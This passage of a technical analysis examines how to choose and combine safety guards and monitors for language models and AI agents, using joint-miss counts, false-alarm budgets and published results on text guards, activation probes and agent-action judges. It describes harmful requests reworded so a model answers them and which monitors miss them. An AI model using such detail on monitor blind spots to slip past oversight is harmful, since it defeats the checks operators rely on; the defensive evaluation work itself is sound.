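The first term is the rate at which both guards would miss the same item if their misses were unrelated, and the second adjusts for overlap. The formula is exact whenever both guards judge the same items. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use it for layers of protection around a language model. They point out that it no longer applies if one layer changes the prompt before passing it to the next. It still applies to two guards that check the same prompt side by side.

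In the running example, the terms are:

| | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|
| Joint misses if unrelated (of 400) | 6 | 8.4 |
| Actual joint misses | 30 | 18 |
| Phi | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Union recall if unrelated | 98.5% | 97.9% |
| Actual union recall | 92.5% | 95.5% |

A team that multiplied the miss rates together would greatly overestimate how well either pair performs and wrongly choose B over C. If the guards' misses are unrelated, the better single guard is always the better addition, because a × b is smaller when b is smaller. The same is true in this example if both candidates have the same phi of zero or more, so ranking candidates by their own recall is sound if they overlap with A to a similar degree. But C can beat B without an unusually low phi. With B's phi at 0.56, C would tie with B at a phi of 0.44 and win at anything lower.

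Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, show how wrong the multiplication can be with real data. They use a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice, and they count a patient as positive if either result is positive, which is the OR rule. The first test found 9 of 10 cancers. Had researchers known only that figure, they would have had to assume a correlation to predict the result of repeating the test:

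| Assumed phi | Predicted sensitivity of two tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% |
| 0.25 | 96.8% |
| 0.50 | 94.5% |
| 0.75 | 92.2% |

The second test found 8 of the 9 cancers the first had found and missed the one the first had missed. Together the two tests had a sensitivity of 90%, the same as the first test alone, and phi was 0.67. Ten cancers are too few for a firm estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 98%. Taking the same test twice is also an extreme case, closer to adding a new version of guard A than to adding a guard from another company. When researchers have only separate studies of each test, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations to see how much the combined result changes. A team with only leaderboard scores could do the same.

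A low phi doesn't guarantee few joint misses, so it isn't a good target in itself. Suppose a fourth guard, D, misses 160 of the 400 unsafe prompts and has a phi of 0.10 with A. The formula gives 31 joint misses, one more than B has with a phi of 0.56. D's misses are only weakly related to A's, but D has so many that it is no better an addition than B. Phi's maximum also varies between pairs. As Alotaibi and Ahmed note, phi can reach 1 only if both guards have the same miss rate. The maximum is 0.79 for A with B and 0.96 for A with C (own calculation), so the same phi can mean nearly complete overlap in one pair and less in another. A team should compare joint misses directly if it can count them, and use phi mainly to estimate them if it can't.

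These measures come from research on classifier ensembles, which are groups of classifiers whose outputs are combined into one decision. In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) sort each pair's right and wrong answers into the same kind of two-by-two table and compare ten measures of how different the classifiers are. One is the correlation, which they credit to Sneath and Sokal's 1973 work on numerical taxonomy. Another is the double-fault measure, the share of items that both classifiers get wrong, which is the joint miss rate when the items are all unsafe prompts. They credit this measure to Giacinto and Roli, who used it in 2001 to select the classifiers least related to each other.

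Kuncheva and Whitaker doubted that such measures are much use for building ensembles, but they judged ensembles by the accuracy of a majority vote, which these measures predict only loosely. Shipp and Kuncheva tried ten measures with ten ways of combining three classifiers. Only the double-fault measure and a measure of item difficulty correlated reasonably with accuracy, and only for majority voting and one other method. Kuncheva and Whitaker's doubt matters less for two guards under the OR rule, because the joint miss rate then determines union recall exactly.

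Some of the other measures would mislead a team choosing a second guard. One is the disagreement measure, the share of items that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. D disagrees with A on 158 unsafe prompts, while B disagrees with A on only 40. But A catches 129 of those 158 prompts and D misses them, so D adds nothing to the pair on those prompts.

### The part of a recall score that counts

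A candidate's recall is a weighted average of two rates, its recall on the prompts that A catches and its recall on the prompts that A misses:

candidate's recall = (1 − a) × (recall on A's catches) + a × (recall on A's misses).

The second rate is the candidate's conditional recall, and only this rate affects what the pair catches. The gain in recall from adding the candidate is a × conditional recall. With A missing 15% of unsafe prompts, the two candidates compare as follows:

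| | Weight | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on the 340 prompts A catches | 85% | 97.1% (330) | 88.8% (302) |
| Recall on the 60 prompts A misses | 15% | 50.0% (30) | 70.0% (42) |
| Overall recall | | 90.0% | 86.0% |
| Gain in recall for the pair | | 7.5 points | 10.5 points |

B catches 16 more prompts than C overall. It catches 28 more of the prompts that A catches, but 12 fewer of those that A misses. B's whole lead comes from prompts that A would have blocked anyway.

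If two guards tend to miss the same harmful prompts, the second guard's recall on the prompts the first one misses is lower than its overall recall. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medical tests. When two tests are positively related, the second is more sensitive among patients who tested positive on the first than among those who tested negative. Karne measured a similar difference using the main model's own refusals in place of a first guard. Llama Guard 3 flagged 31% of the harmful prompts in StrongREJECT that the model refused and 5% of those it answered.

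The better the first guard, A, is, the less a candidate's overall recall depends on the prompts A misses, which are the ones that matter when choosing a second guard. If A caught 95% of unsafe prompts, a candidate that caught all of A's misses would score only 5 points higher in overall recall than one that caught none of them, if they did equally well on the rest. The second candidate could close that gap by doing slightly better on prompts A already catches. Teams with a strong first guard therefore learn the least from a candidate's overall score. They also have the least to gain from a second guard, since the gain in recall can't exceed the share of unsafe prompts that A misses.

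Conditional recall has a precedent in language processing. Brill and Wu, in *Classifier Combination for Improved Lexical Disambiguation*, compared four taggers, which are programs that label each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. They defined a "complementary rate" as the share of one tagger's errors that another tagger gets right. Their best tagger made 8,400 errors on a test set of about 265,000 words, and the other three compared with it as follows:

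| Tagger | Own errors | Share of the best tagger's errors it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation-based | 8,980 | 37.7% |
| Trigram | 9,628 | 33.5% |
| Unigram | 17,856 | 34.9% |

The most accurate of the three candidate partners was also the best complement, so ranking by accuracy would have picked the right one. But the unigram tagger, which ignores a word's context, correctly tagged slightly more of the words the best tagger got wrong than the trigram tagger did, even though it made nearly twice as many errors overall.

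For taggers, a high complementary rate only sets an upper limit on the improvement, because a combined system still needs a way to choose the right tagger when two disagree. Brill and Wu found that a simple vote among the best three taggers cut errors by only 6.9%. Two guards under the OR rule achieve the full gain in recall, because the pair flags a prompt whenever either guard does. For the same reason, the pair also raises every false alarm that either guard raises on safe prompts.

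## What does the second guard cost in false alarms, and what should the pair be compared with?

A safe prompt that both guards flag counts as only one false alarm for the pair. If the guards' false-positive rates are f₁ and f₂, then

pair's false-positive rate = f₁ + f₂ − share of safe items that both flag.

The rate is lowest when all of one guard's false alarms are also false alarms of the other, and highest when the guards never flag the same safe item, so

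max(f₁, f₂) ≤ pair's false-positive rate ≤ f₁ + f₂.

Medical statisticians use the same upper limit when they apply the OR rule to two tests; *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* takes it from a textbook by Pepe.

Overlap between the guards hurts on unsafe prompts, where it means joint misses, but helps on safe ones, where it keeps the total number of false alarms down. The ideal partner for guard A would miss different unsafe prompts and flag the same safe ones. In the invented example, neither candidate does both:

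| Safe prompts flagged (of 600) | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|
| By A | 30 | 30 |
| By the candidate | 24 | 36 |
| By both | 18 | 6 |
| By the candidate only | 6 | 30 |
| By the pair | 36 (6%) | 60 (10%) |
| Possible range for the pair | 30 to 54 | 36 to 66 |

B behaves much like A on both safe and unsafe prompts, so it adds few catches and few false alarms. Pairing A with C instead of B catches 12 more of the 400 unsafe prompts but also flags 24 more of the 600 safe ones. Real traffic usually contains a much smaller share of unsafe prompts than this benchmark. If only 1% of prompts were unsafe, choosing C over B would cause about 130 extra false alarms for each extra catch (own calculation).

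When two guards both have low false-positive rates, the pair's rate is close to the sum of the two unless their false alarms overlap heavily. With each of Karne's seven guards set to flag 1% of the 10,000 harmless prompts, any two together flagged between 1.5% and 1.9%. Each pair therefore shared roughly 10 to 50 false alarms (own calculation), compared with about one expected by chance. Even with this overlap, adding a second guard raised the number of false alarms by 50% to 90%.

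Two medical studies found similar increases in false alarms. In *Use of multiple inflammatory marker tests in primary care*, one blood marker of inflammation gave false positives in 19.3% of the people tested, and counting a positive result on either of two markers raised that to 32.5%. *Combination of Different Fecal Immunochemical Tests in Colorectal Cancer Screening* (Gies, Cuk and colleagues, 2019) compared nine brands of stool test on the same samples. The median rank correlation between two brands' measurements was 0.89 for people with cancer but only 0.44 for people with neither cancer nor advanced adenomas (growths that can become cancerous). A second brand therefore found few new cases but raised many new false alarms.

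### Adding, replacing or loosening

A comparison between the pair and guard A alone leaves out two cheaper options. The team could replace A with the candidate, or keep A and lower its threshold. Here is how replacement looks in the example:

| Option | Misses (of 400) | False alarms (of 600) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 60 | 30 | 0.883 |
| B alone | 40 | 24 | 0.918 |
| A with B | 30 | 36 | 0.918 |
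| A with C | 18 | 60 | 0.907 |

The pair of A and B has the same F1 as B alone. Replacing A with B removes 20 misses and 6 false alarms, and the team still runs only one guard. Running A alongside B catches 10 more unsafe prompts than B alone but adds 12 false alarms. Some operators may find that worthwhile, but the gain is much smaller than the 30 extra catches B appears to add when the pair is compared with A alone. The team could also drop A and run B with C, but the counts for A with each candidate don't determine how well B and C would do together.

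F1 alone can't settle the choice, because an OR rule can raise it on one benchmark and lower it on another. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) apply the OR rule to two outputs of a single guard, one that classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe and one that assigns it to categories of harm. Adding the second output raised F1 from 93.4 to 97.7 on SimpleSafetyTests, which consists largely of clearly harmful prompts, but lowered it from 73.0 to 69.0 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. Adding a third output, which detects jailbreaks, lowered the OpenAI figure to 66.9, which they attribute to false positives on borderline prompts. They kept the two-output version because it had the best average over five benchmarks, but a different mix of benchmarks could have favored another version.

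Karne's results for single guards show how much an operator can gain by lowering a threshold. He rewrote 647 harmful requests in three degrees of bluntness. Google's Gemma 4 31B refused 344 of them in blunt wording but answered them in softer wording. A guard misses one of these 344 if it leaves unflagged a wording that the model answers. The misses fall as the threshold loosens:

| Guard | Misses at 1% false positives | At 2% | At 5% |
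|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 162 | 112 | 108 (at 4%) |
| WildGuard | 177 | 133 | 80 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 164 | 103 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 309 | 294 |

If a team sets WildGuard to flag 1% of safe prompts and adds a second guard set to the same rate, the pair may flag nearly 2%. WildGuard alone would catch 44 more of the harmful requests at a 2% false-alarm rate than at 1%. The second guard is an improvement only if it adds more than 44 catches, since the team could lower WildGuard's threshold without running another model.

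For a team using Llama Guard 3 at a 1% false positive rate, doubling that rate gains only 12 catches, while switching to WildGuard at 1% gains 144. Replacement is therefore the stronger baseline for judging a pair in this case. The best single guard also depends on the false positive rate the operator will accept. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has the fewest misses at 1% and 2%, and WildGuard has the fewest at 5%.

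### Giving the pair and the single guards the same budget

A fair test tunes the pair and every single guard to the same false-positive limit, then compares their recall. Each guard in the pair usually needs a stricter threshold than it would have alone, because the other guard's false alarms also count toward the limit. Setting each guard to 1% separately doesn't guarantee that the pair stays within 1%. *ReAP* (2026), a system that monitors robots for signs of failure, combines two separately calibrated detectors under the OR rule. The paper notes that a limit on each detector's false alarms doesn't carry over to the combination, so it measures the combined rate on separate data.

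The test needs every guard's score on every item. With 10,000 safe prompts and a budget of 1%, it goes as follows:

1. For each guard, sort the safe prompts by score, from most to least suspicious. The ranks put the guards on a common scale, which raw scores don't, because a score of 0.9 from one guard may be as unusual as 0.6 from another.
2. For each guard alone, set the threshold so that it flags its 100 highest-ranked safe prompts.
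3. For the pair, start with the same thresholds and count the safe prompts that at least one guard flags. If the two lists of 100 share 20 prompts, the pair flags 180, which is over budget.
4. Tighten both thresholds together until the pair flags no more than 100. If the guards share 10 prompts when each flags 55, the pair flags exactly 100. Each guard's final number must be between 50, if they share nothing, and 100, if they share everything.
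5. Keep all the thresholds fixed and run the unsafe prompts. Count how many the pair catches and how many each guard catches alone.
6. Compare the pair with the best single guard, including guards the team doesn't yet use.

Karne tested pairs this way, and with a shared budget of 1% no pair under the OR rule beat the best single guard.

Tightening both thresholds equally can make a pair look worse than it could be. If one guard is much weaker, it uses up a large part of the false-alarm budget and catches little. The team could instead try unequal splits, such as 80 false alarms for one guard and 30 for the other, with 10 shared. With a free choice of split, the best pair can never do worse on the test data than its better member, because one possible split gives that member the whole budget. The pair therefore has to beat its better member by enough to justify running two guards. A team that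 tries many splits should choose among them on one set of unsafe prompts and measure recall on another, because the best of many results is partly luck.

Sometimes the team can't change the first guard's threshold, perhaps because a vendor controls it. The second guard's new false alarms must then fit within what remains of the team's false-alarm limit. Suppose that guard A stays at 30 false alarms and the team allows the pair 36. B adds 6, so it fits as it is. C adds 30, so the team would have to tighten its threshold until it added only 6. C currently catches 42 of A's misses, and it would lose some of them at the tighter threshold. It would still be the better addition if it kept more than 30, the number B catches. C's published recall and F1 don't show how many it would keep.

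A published F1 score describes a guard at one threshold, usually the default, but the test requires the guard's recall at other thresholds and its overlap with the other guard on both safe and unsafe prompts. For example, Zaratiana and colleagues fix the threshold for harm categories at 0.5 on every benchmark, so their comparison doesn't show whether a lower threshold on the safe-or-unsafe output would have done as well as adding the harm categories.

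Guards can also seem to differ in quality when the real difference is how strict their default thresholds are. For example, Gies and colleagues compared nine stool tests whose sensitivity for cancers and advanced adenomas ranged from 21.8% to 46.3% at the manufacturers' cutoffs. When they adjusted the cutoffs to give every test a specificity of 96.7%, sensitivity ranged only from 21.3% to 23.6%, so nearly all of the apparent difference in quality had come from the cutoffs.

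Pairing looked different after the adjustment too:

| Cutoffs | Median change in sensitivity from pairing | Median change in specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' own | +1.2 points | −6.7 points |
| Adjusted to 96.7% specificity for each test | +2.8 points | −1.0 points |

Pairing tests with adjusted cutoffs gains only slightly more sensitivity than loosening the cutoff of a single test, for the same loss of specificity. Median sensitivity for single tests was 22.7% at a specificity of 96.7%, and 34.7% at the manufacturers' cutoffs, where median specificity was 91.3%. That is a gain of about 2.2 points of sensitivity for each point of specificity lost, against 2.8 for pairing (own calculation, and a rough one, because the medians come from different tests). The area under the curve, which covers all possible cutoffs, was also similar, at 72.1% for the best single test and 72.8% for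 the best pair, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Gies and colleagues advise screening programmes to choose one test on practical grounds such as cost and ease of use, and to set its cutoff for the specificity they want. Guards from different companies may differ more than brands of stool test, which all measure blood, so the result doesn't show that pairing guards would help as little.

### The budget depends on the safe prompts

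A false-positive budget of 1% means 1% of a particular collection of safe prompts. Karne's main thresholds come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. He repeated the work with LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chatbot conversations, filtered in the same way. Thresholds that flagged 1% of the WildChat prompts flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the LMSYS prompts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), which studies guards that read a model's internal activations, classes such a guard as damaged if an update to the model at least doubles its false positives. Switching from WildChat to LMSYS prompts at least doubled the false-positive rate of all seven of Karne's guards, which would count as damage by that standard.

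To keep false positives at 1% on LMSYS, Karne had to tighten the thresholds until they flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. The guards then missed many more of the 344 harmful requests:

| Guard | Misses with thresholds set on WildChat | Misses with thresholds set on LMSYS |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 162 | 270 |
| WildGuard | 177 | 258 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 330 |
| Attention probe | 259 | 328 |
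| Latent Guard | 261 | 283 |
| Linear probe | 270 | 326 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 330 |

The two probes and Latent Guard read the main model's activations, and the other four guards read the text. The best single guard is gpt-oss-safeguard on the first pool and WildGuard on the second, so a team's choice of safe prompts could change which guard it chooses and which guard a pair has to outperform.

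The change at the top is weak evidence by itself. The gaps of 15 and 12 requests are each about one standard error if the guards' errors are independent (own calculation). The scores of gpt-oss-safeguard cluster so tightly around 1 that its 1% threshold is within a hundred-millionth of 1, and numerical noise changes its verdict on 17% to 25% of requests from run to run. A majority vote over three runs gave 153 misses instead of 162. The clustering also prevents exact tuning, so the earlier table shows this guard at 4% instead of 5%.

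The changes lower in the ranking are harder to attribute to chance. Qwen3Guard falls from third place to a tie for last, and Latent Guard rises from fifth to third. With thresholds set on LMSYS, Latent Guard misses 47 fewer requests than Qwen3Guard, a gap of about six standard errors under the same assumption (own calculation). Several differences between the two pools could contribute to these changes. For example, 79% of the LMSYS prompts are in English, compared with 46% of the WildChat prompts, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contain markers where personal details have been removed.

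An operator should therefore set thresholds on a large sample of safe prompts from its own traffic. With the 600 safe prompts in the invented benchmark, a 1% limit would allow only 6 false alarms, and the measured rate would have a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.1 points (own calculation). The operator also has to remove unsafe prompts from the sample first. Otherwise, correct flags will be counted as false alarms, and the operator will set a threshold at which the guard flags too few prompts.

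## What do measured pairs of guards show?

Researchers rarely publish results for pairs of guards. Karne tested every pair of seven monitors, and *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested combinations of checks on AI agents' actions. In both papers, the candidate with the best individual score is sometimes, but not always, the best partner for the guard already in use. Older studies of antivirus programs also measured pairs, but only on malicious files.

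### Seven monitors on 344 harmful requests

Karne's test set is the 344 harmful requests from the previous section. Gemma 4 31B refuses each of them in one wording and answers it in another. He drew eight responses to each wording, and a language model judged whether each response complied. For 297 of the 344 requests, two automatic graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful. Human annotators checked 200 of the answers and rated nearly all of them harmful.

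Four of the monitors are text guards. The linear probe and the attention probe are small classifiers that Karne trained on Gemma's activations. Latent Guard, which needs no training, compares a prompt's activations with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. A pair misses a request if neither monitor flags it in any wording that the model answers.

This table gives the number of joint misses for every pair, with each monitor set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The candidates run from left to right in order of their own misses, fewest first:

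| First monitor | Misses alone | gpt-oss-safeguard | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard | Attention probe | Latent Guard | Linear probe | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | – | 108 | 121 | 116 | 118 | 129 | 144 |
| WildGuard | 177 | 108 | – | 166 | 162 | 152 | 161 | 175 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 121 | 166 | – | 219 | 201 | 214 | 240 |
| Attention probe | 259 | 116 | 162 | 219 | – | 223 | 231 | 253 |
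| Latent Guard | 261 | 118 | 152 | 201 | 223 | – | 231 | 245 |
| Linear probe | 270 | 129 | 161 | 214 | 231 | 231 | – | 252 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 144 | 175 | 240 | 253 | 245 | 252 | – |

The joint misses in each row mostly rise from left to right, as they would if better single monitors always made better partners. The leftmost candidate is the best partner in all seven rows, so a team free to choose any of the seven could have relied on single scores. For example, a team that already runs gpt-oss-safeguard would pick WildGuard, the best remaining monitor by single score, and that pair has the fewest joint misses in the table, at 108.

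The rest of the ranking is less reliable. The table allows 105 comparisons between two candidates to pair with the same first monitor. In 93 of them, the candidate with fewer misses alone also leaves fewer joint misses. The order is reversed in 11, and the candidates tie in one (own calculation). In every reversal, the candidates' individual miss counts differ by at most 25.

The largest reversal is between two candidates for a team that runs Qwen3Guard. Latent Guard leaves 18 fewer joint misses than the attention probe, but the two have almost equal scores alone, so those scores give little reason to prefer either. A reversal of 14 joint misses matters more because the candidates' own scores are further apart. It affects a team that runs WildGuard and can't use gpt-oss-safeguard, a plausible restriction because that model's verdicts change between runs and it has 120 billion parameters,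 compared with Qwen3Guard's 8 billion. Qwen3Guard has the best score of the remaining monitors, with 245 misses, but ranks fourth of the five as a partner because it catches only 11 of the 177 requests that WildGuard misses. Latent Guard misses 261 requests alone but catches 25 of those 177. WildGuard's misses correlate more strongly with Qwen3Guard's (phi of about 0.51) than with Latent Guard's (about 0.24; own calculation).

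Latent Guard's advantage as a partner is less likely to be due to chance than Qwen3Guard's lead as a single monitor. Qwen3Guard's lead of 16 misses is about 1.6 standard errors. Latent Guard's advantage of 14 joint misses is between 2.4 and 3.8 standard errors, depending on how many of WildGuard's misses both candidates catch (own calculation). But Latent Guard's advantage is also the second largest of the 11 reversals, so its size may be partly due to chance.

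All 11 reversals involve at least one monitor that reads the model's activations. Among the four text guards, ranking possible partners by their individual scores gives the right order whichever guard is chosen first. This matters to teams that use their main model through another company's service, because these teams usually can't read the activations and so can't install Latent Guard or a probe. Four guards are too few to establish a general rule.

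### The same pairs with equal false alarms

Latent Guard's extra catches come with extra false alarms. Latent Guard and WildGuard together flag 1.9% of harmless prompts, while Qwen3Guard and WildGuard together flag 1.5%. Karne's comparison removes this difference by using a shared 1% limit on false alarms. Karne also tried a second way of combining monitors, which converts each monitor's score to a rank among the harmless prompts, averages the two ranks, and flags the requests with the highest averages.

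For a team that starts with WildGuard, which misses 177 requests alone at 1%, the results are:

| Candidate | Misses alone | Joint misses, each monitor at 1% | Pair's false-positive rate | Misses under the OR rule, pair at 1% (95% interval) | Misses with averaged ranks, pair at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 108 | 1.8% | 163 (145–180) | 133 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 166 | 1.5% | 203 (185–222) | 181 |
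| Attention probe | 259 | 162 | 1.7% | 205 (188–224) | 194 |
| Latent Guard | 261 | 152 | 1.9% | 194 (175–214) | 228 |
| Linear probe | 270 | 161 | 1.8% | 210 (192–229) | 203 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 175 | 1.8% | 219 (202–238) | 296 |

Without gpt-oss-safeguard, Latent Guard is still the best partner under the OR rule at 1%, but its lead over Qwen3Guard shrinks from 14 requests to 9. Their intervals overlap widely. Qwen3Guard moves up from fourth to second. If the team averages ranks instead, Qwen3Guard is the best of the five and Latent Guard is next to last. The best partner therefore depends on both how the team combines the guards and which requests each guard misses.

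None of these five candidates is worth adding to WildGuard at this false-alarm limit, since WildGuard alone misses fewer requests than any of the pairs under either method. Of the study's 21 OR pairs, 18 miss more requests at 1% than their better member does alone, two miss the same number, and only the attention probe with Latent Guard misses fewer, with 250 against 259 (own calculation). Adding more monitors doesn't help either, as all seven together miss 184 at 1%.

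The best OR pair at a 1% false-positive rate, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, misses 163 requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone misses 153. This is weak evidence that the pair is worse, because the pair's 95% interval includes 153, and Karne's other count for gpt-oss-safeguard, an unstable monitor, is 162. With both monitors at their original thresholds, the pair misses 108 requests at a false-positive rate of 1.8%. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone misses 116, so adding WildGuard catches about 8 more requests, not the 45 suggested by comparing 108 with 153.

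Averaging the ranks from the same two monitors leaves 133 misses, and this is the only one of the 21 averaged pairs that beats the best single monitor. Averaging can flag a request that scores fairly high on both monitors even if neither score would be enough alone. It leaves fewer misses than the OR rule in 13 of the 21 pairs (own calculation). It leaves more misses in all six pairs that include Llama Guard 3, because that guard's low ranks for harmful requests pull the average down.

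Karne concludes that combining monitors fails because they miss the same kind of request. At the stricter thresholds, 15 of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than expected if their misses were unrelated. But the excess is at most 23 requests, and for 17 pairs the expected number lies inside the 95% interval (own calculation). Even with unrelated misses, only one pair would have beaten the best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, by 149 misses to 153. Overlap is therefore only part of the explanation, because the stricter thresholds would have kept the other 20 pairs behind gpt-oss-safeguard anyway.

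The results cover only single messages in English, and language models wrote most of the wordings. Karne tested single text guards with a second protected model, Qwen3-32B, but the pair results are for Gemma only. Three of the monitors read the activations of the model whose answers decided which requests entered the test set, so they might rank differently on another selection of harmful requests. The ranking of single monitors also depends on which harmless prompts are used to set the thresholds, and the ranking of partners may too.

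### A rule layer and four model judges

Yang tested five checks that run before an AI agent carries out an action, such as running a command. One is a rule layer, which compares the action's text with 174 fixed patterns. The other four are language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each check returns a verdict of allow, warn, block or review, where review sends the action to a person. The test set has 1,119 labelled actions, and Yang counted misses among the 560 that should be blocked.

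To find out what a check adds, Yang started from stacks of three judges. There are four ways to choose three judges from four. For each stack, he counted how many of the harmful actions that it let through the rule layer would catch, and how many the remaining judge would catch. He then summed the counts over the four stacks and repeated the exercise with two other rule layers. If a review verdict counts as a miss, the totals are:

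| Addition | Own miss rate | New catches over the four stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with an extra pack of rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| The fourth judge | 13.3% (average) | 22 |
| A simple list of 50 blocked patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer and the average judge have nearly the same miss rate, so a team comparing guards by their individual scores would have had no reason to prefer the rule layer. But the rule layer adds about four times as many catches as the average judge.

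The extra pack of rules, written for cloud services, lets the rule layer catch 16 more of the 560 harmful actions (own calculation). A benchmark for single guards would show the rule layer's miss rate falling by a fifth. But the pack adds nothing to any of the four stacks, because their judges already catch all 16 actions. This result covers only one pack and 16 actions, nearly all from one part of the test set, so other additions to a rule layer may well be more useful.

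A check with a high miss rate isn't necessarily a good partner either. The list of 50 patterns misses six in seven harmful actions, and adding it catches only 9 more.

The total of 86 counts some actions more than once. All four judges miss the same 19 harmful actions, and the rule layer catches 17 of them. All four stacks miss those 17, so each counts four times. The rule layer's 86 catches cover 35 different actions, while the fourth judge's 22 catches are all different actions (own calculation). Averaged over the four stacks, a team with three judges would gain about 21 or 22 catches from the rule layer and 5 or 6 from a fourth judge.

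### What counting "review" as a catch changes

A guard can send an action for review instead of allowing or blocking it. Counting a review as a catch is reasonable if someone checks every such action before it runs, but if nobody does, the guard hasn't stopped anything. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so he reports every result twice, once counting reviews as catches and once not.

The choice matters because the judges return "review" at very different rates. On the 560 harmful actions, GPT-5.5 returns it 47 times, Haiku 17, Sonnet 12, Opus 2 and the rule layer 3. If reviews count as misses, GPT-5.5's own misses rise from 8, an outstanding result, to 55, an ordinary one.

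It also changes which partner a team should choose. The next table gives the number of misses for a team that starts with one judge and adds either the rule layer or the other judge with the fewest misses of its own. The misses for single judges are own calculations from Yang's counts:

| Judge in use | Alone, review as miss | With best other judge | With rule layer | Alone, review as catch | With best other judge | With rule layer |
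|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 27 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Opus | 61 | 27 | 7 | 59 | 6 | 7 |
| Haiku | 76 | 31 | 14 | 59 | 6 | 9 |
| Sonnet | 107 | 32 | 14 | 95 | 5 | 10 |

The rule layer alone misses 78 harmful actions if a review counts as a miss. By that measure, it ranks third of the four candidates for a team running GPT-5.5, Opus or Haiku, and last for a team running Sonnet. Yet it is the best partner for all four models. In every case, adding the candidate with the best individual score instead would leave at least twice as many harmful actions uncaught.

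If a review counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 has by far the best single score and is also the best partner for the other three judges. Its advantage over the rule layer as a partner is only one to five actions, too few to be sure which is better. But the team would no longer go badly wrong by choosing on single scores, because GPT-5.5 misses only 8 of 560 actions by itself, so any pair that includes it can miss very few.

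Counting reviews as catches also changes how much a fourth judge appears to add. GPT-5.5 appears to add 21 catches to a stack of the three Claude judges, but 8 of those are reviews. When reviews don't count, the rule layer's total over the four stacks falls from 86 to 31, and 22 of the 31 come from the one stack without GPT-5.5. The fourth judge's total falls only from 22 to 21.

Yang lists five conclusions that changed with how reviews were counted. Counting reviews as catches favoured GPT-5.5 each time. Guards for chatbots can raise the same problem. Qwen Guard's rank and its value as a partner could both depend on how its "controversial" label is counted, because an item with that label may or may not count as a joint miss.

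### How far the rule layer's advantage extends

The test favours the rule layer in some respects. Yang also wrote the system that contains the rule layer, and the test actions come from the same project. The developers had tuned the rules on one of the test set's three parts and had added rules after seeing failures on another. The rule layer misses about 6% of harmful actions on those two parts. On the third, held-out part, which is largely about cloud services and software infrastructure, it misses 46 of 87 (53%).

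Pairs of the rule layer and a judge beat pairs of judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons on the part where the developers patched the rules after failures, with reviews counted as misses. They beat them in only 1 of 12 on the held-out part, although its 87 actions are too few to settle most of these comparisons. An operator whose agents do unfamiliar work may therefore gain much less from the rule layer than the pooled figures suggest. In another test, on 558 risky commands from a different research team, the rule layer missed 431 and the three Claude judges each missed between 336 and 407.

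Yang also counts the added catches without tuning the stacks to the same false-alarm rate, and counts false alarms separately, on 379 actions that should be allowed. The rule layer's 86 catches are therefore like Karne's results with each monitor at its own threshold, not his stricter test at a shared 1% false-alarm rate.

Changes in model version also add uncertainty. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the service answered 50 of 112 batches with Claude Opus 4.8. The records for GPT-5.5 don't include a version or a date. When he repeated the test with specified versions, counting reviews as catches, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions and raised 76 false alarms, whereas Sonnet 5 had missed 95 and raised 4. One of the main results also changed with an earlier set of verdicts from the same three Claude tiers. In that set, the fourth judge added 22 catches and the rule layer 20 when reviews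 counted as catches. When reviews counted as misses, the rule layer added 68 and the fourth judge 21.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured 21 pairs of safeguards under attack and found no pair whose failures were distinguishably more correlated than those of two attack runs against an unprotected model. But each safeguard faced its own set of prompts, so the correlations don't measure how often both safeguards in a pair miss the same prompt.

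### Pairs of antivirus engines

Antivirus researchers studied the same kind of choice more than a decade earlier. *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009) tested 32 engines on 1,599 malicious files that a network of decoy computers had collected in 2008. Each engine scanned every file daily for about 30 days, using its latest updates. No file escaped all 32 engines, and only one was detected by every engine throughout. The hardest file to detect escaped 21 engines at least once.

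Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity for Security*, used these data to count the failures of every possible combination. They treated each file on each day as a separate test, which gave up to 47,970 tests per engine, and removed the six engines that failed more than 10% of them. None of the remaining 26 engines was perfect, but many combinations were:

| Engines combined under the OR rule | Possible combinations | Combinations with no misses | Share with no misses |
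|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 325 | 80 | 25% |
| 3 | 2,600 | 1,353 | 52% |
| 4 | 14,950 | 10,985 | 73% |
| 5 | 65,780 | 57,033 | 87% |

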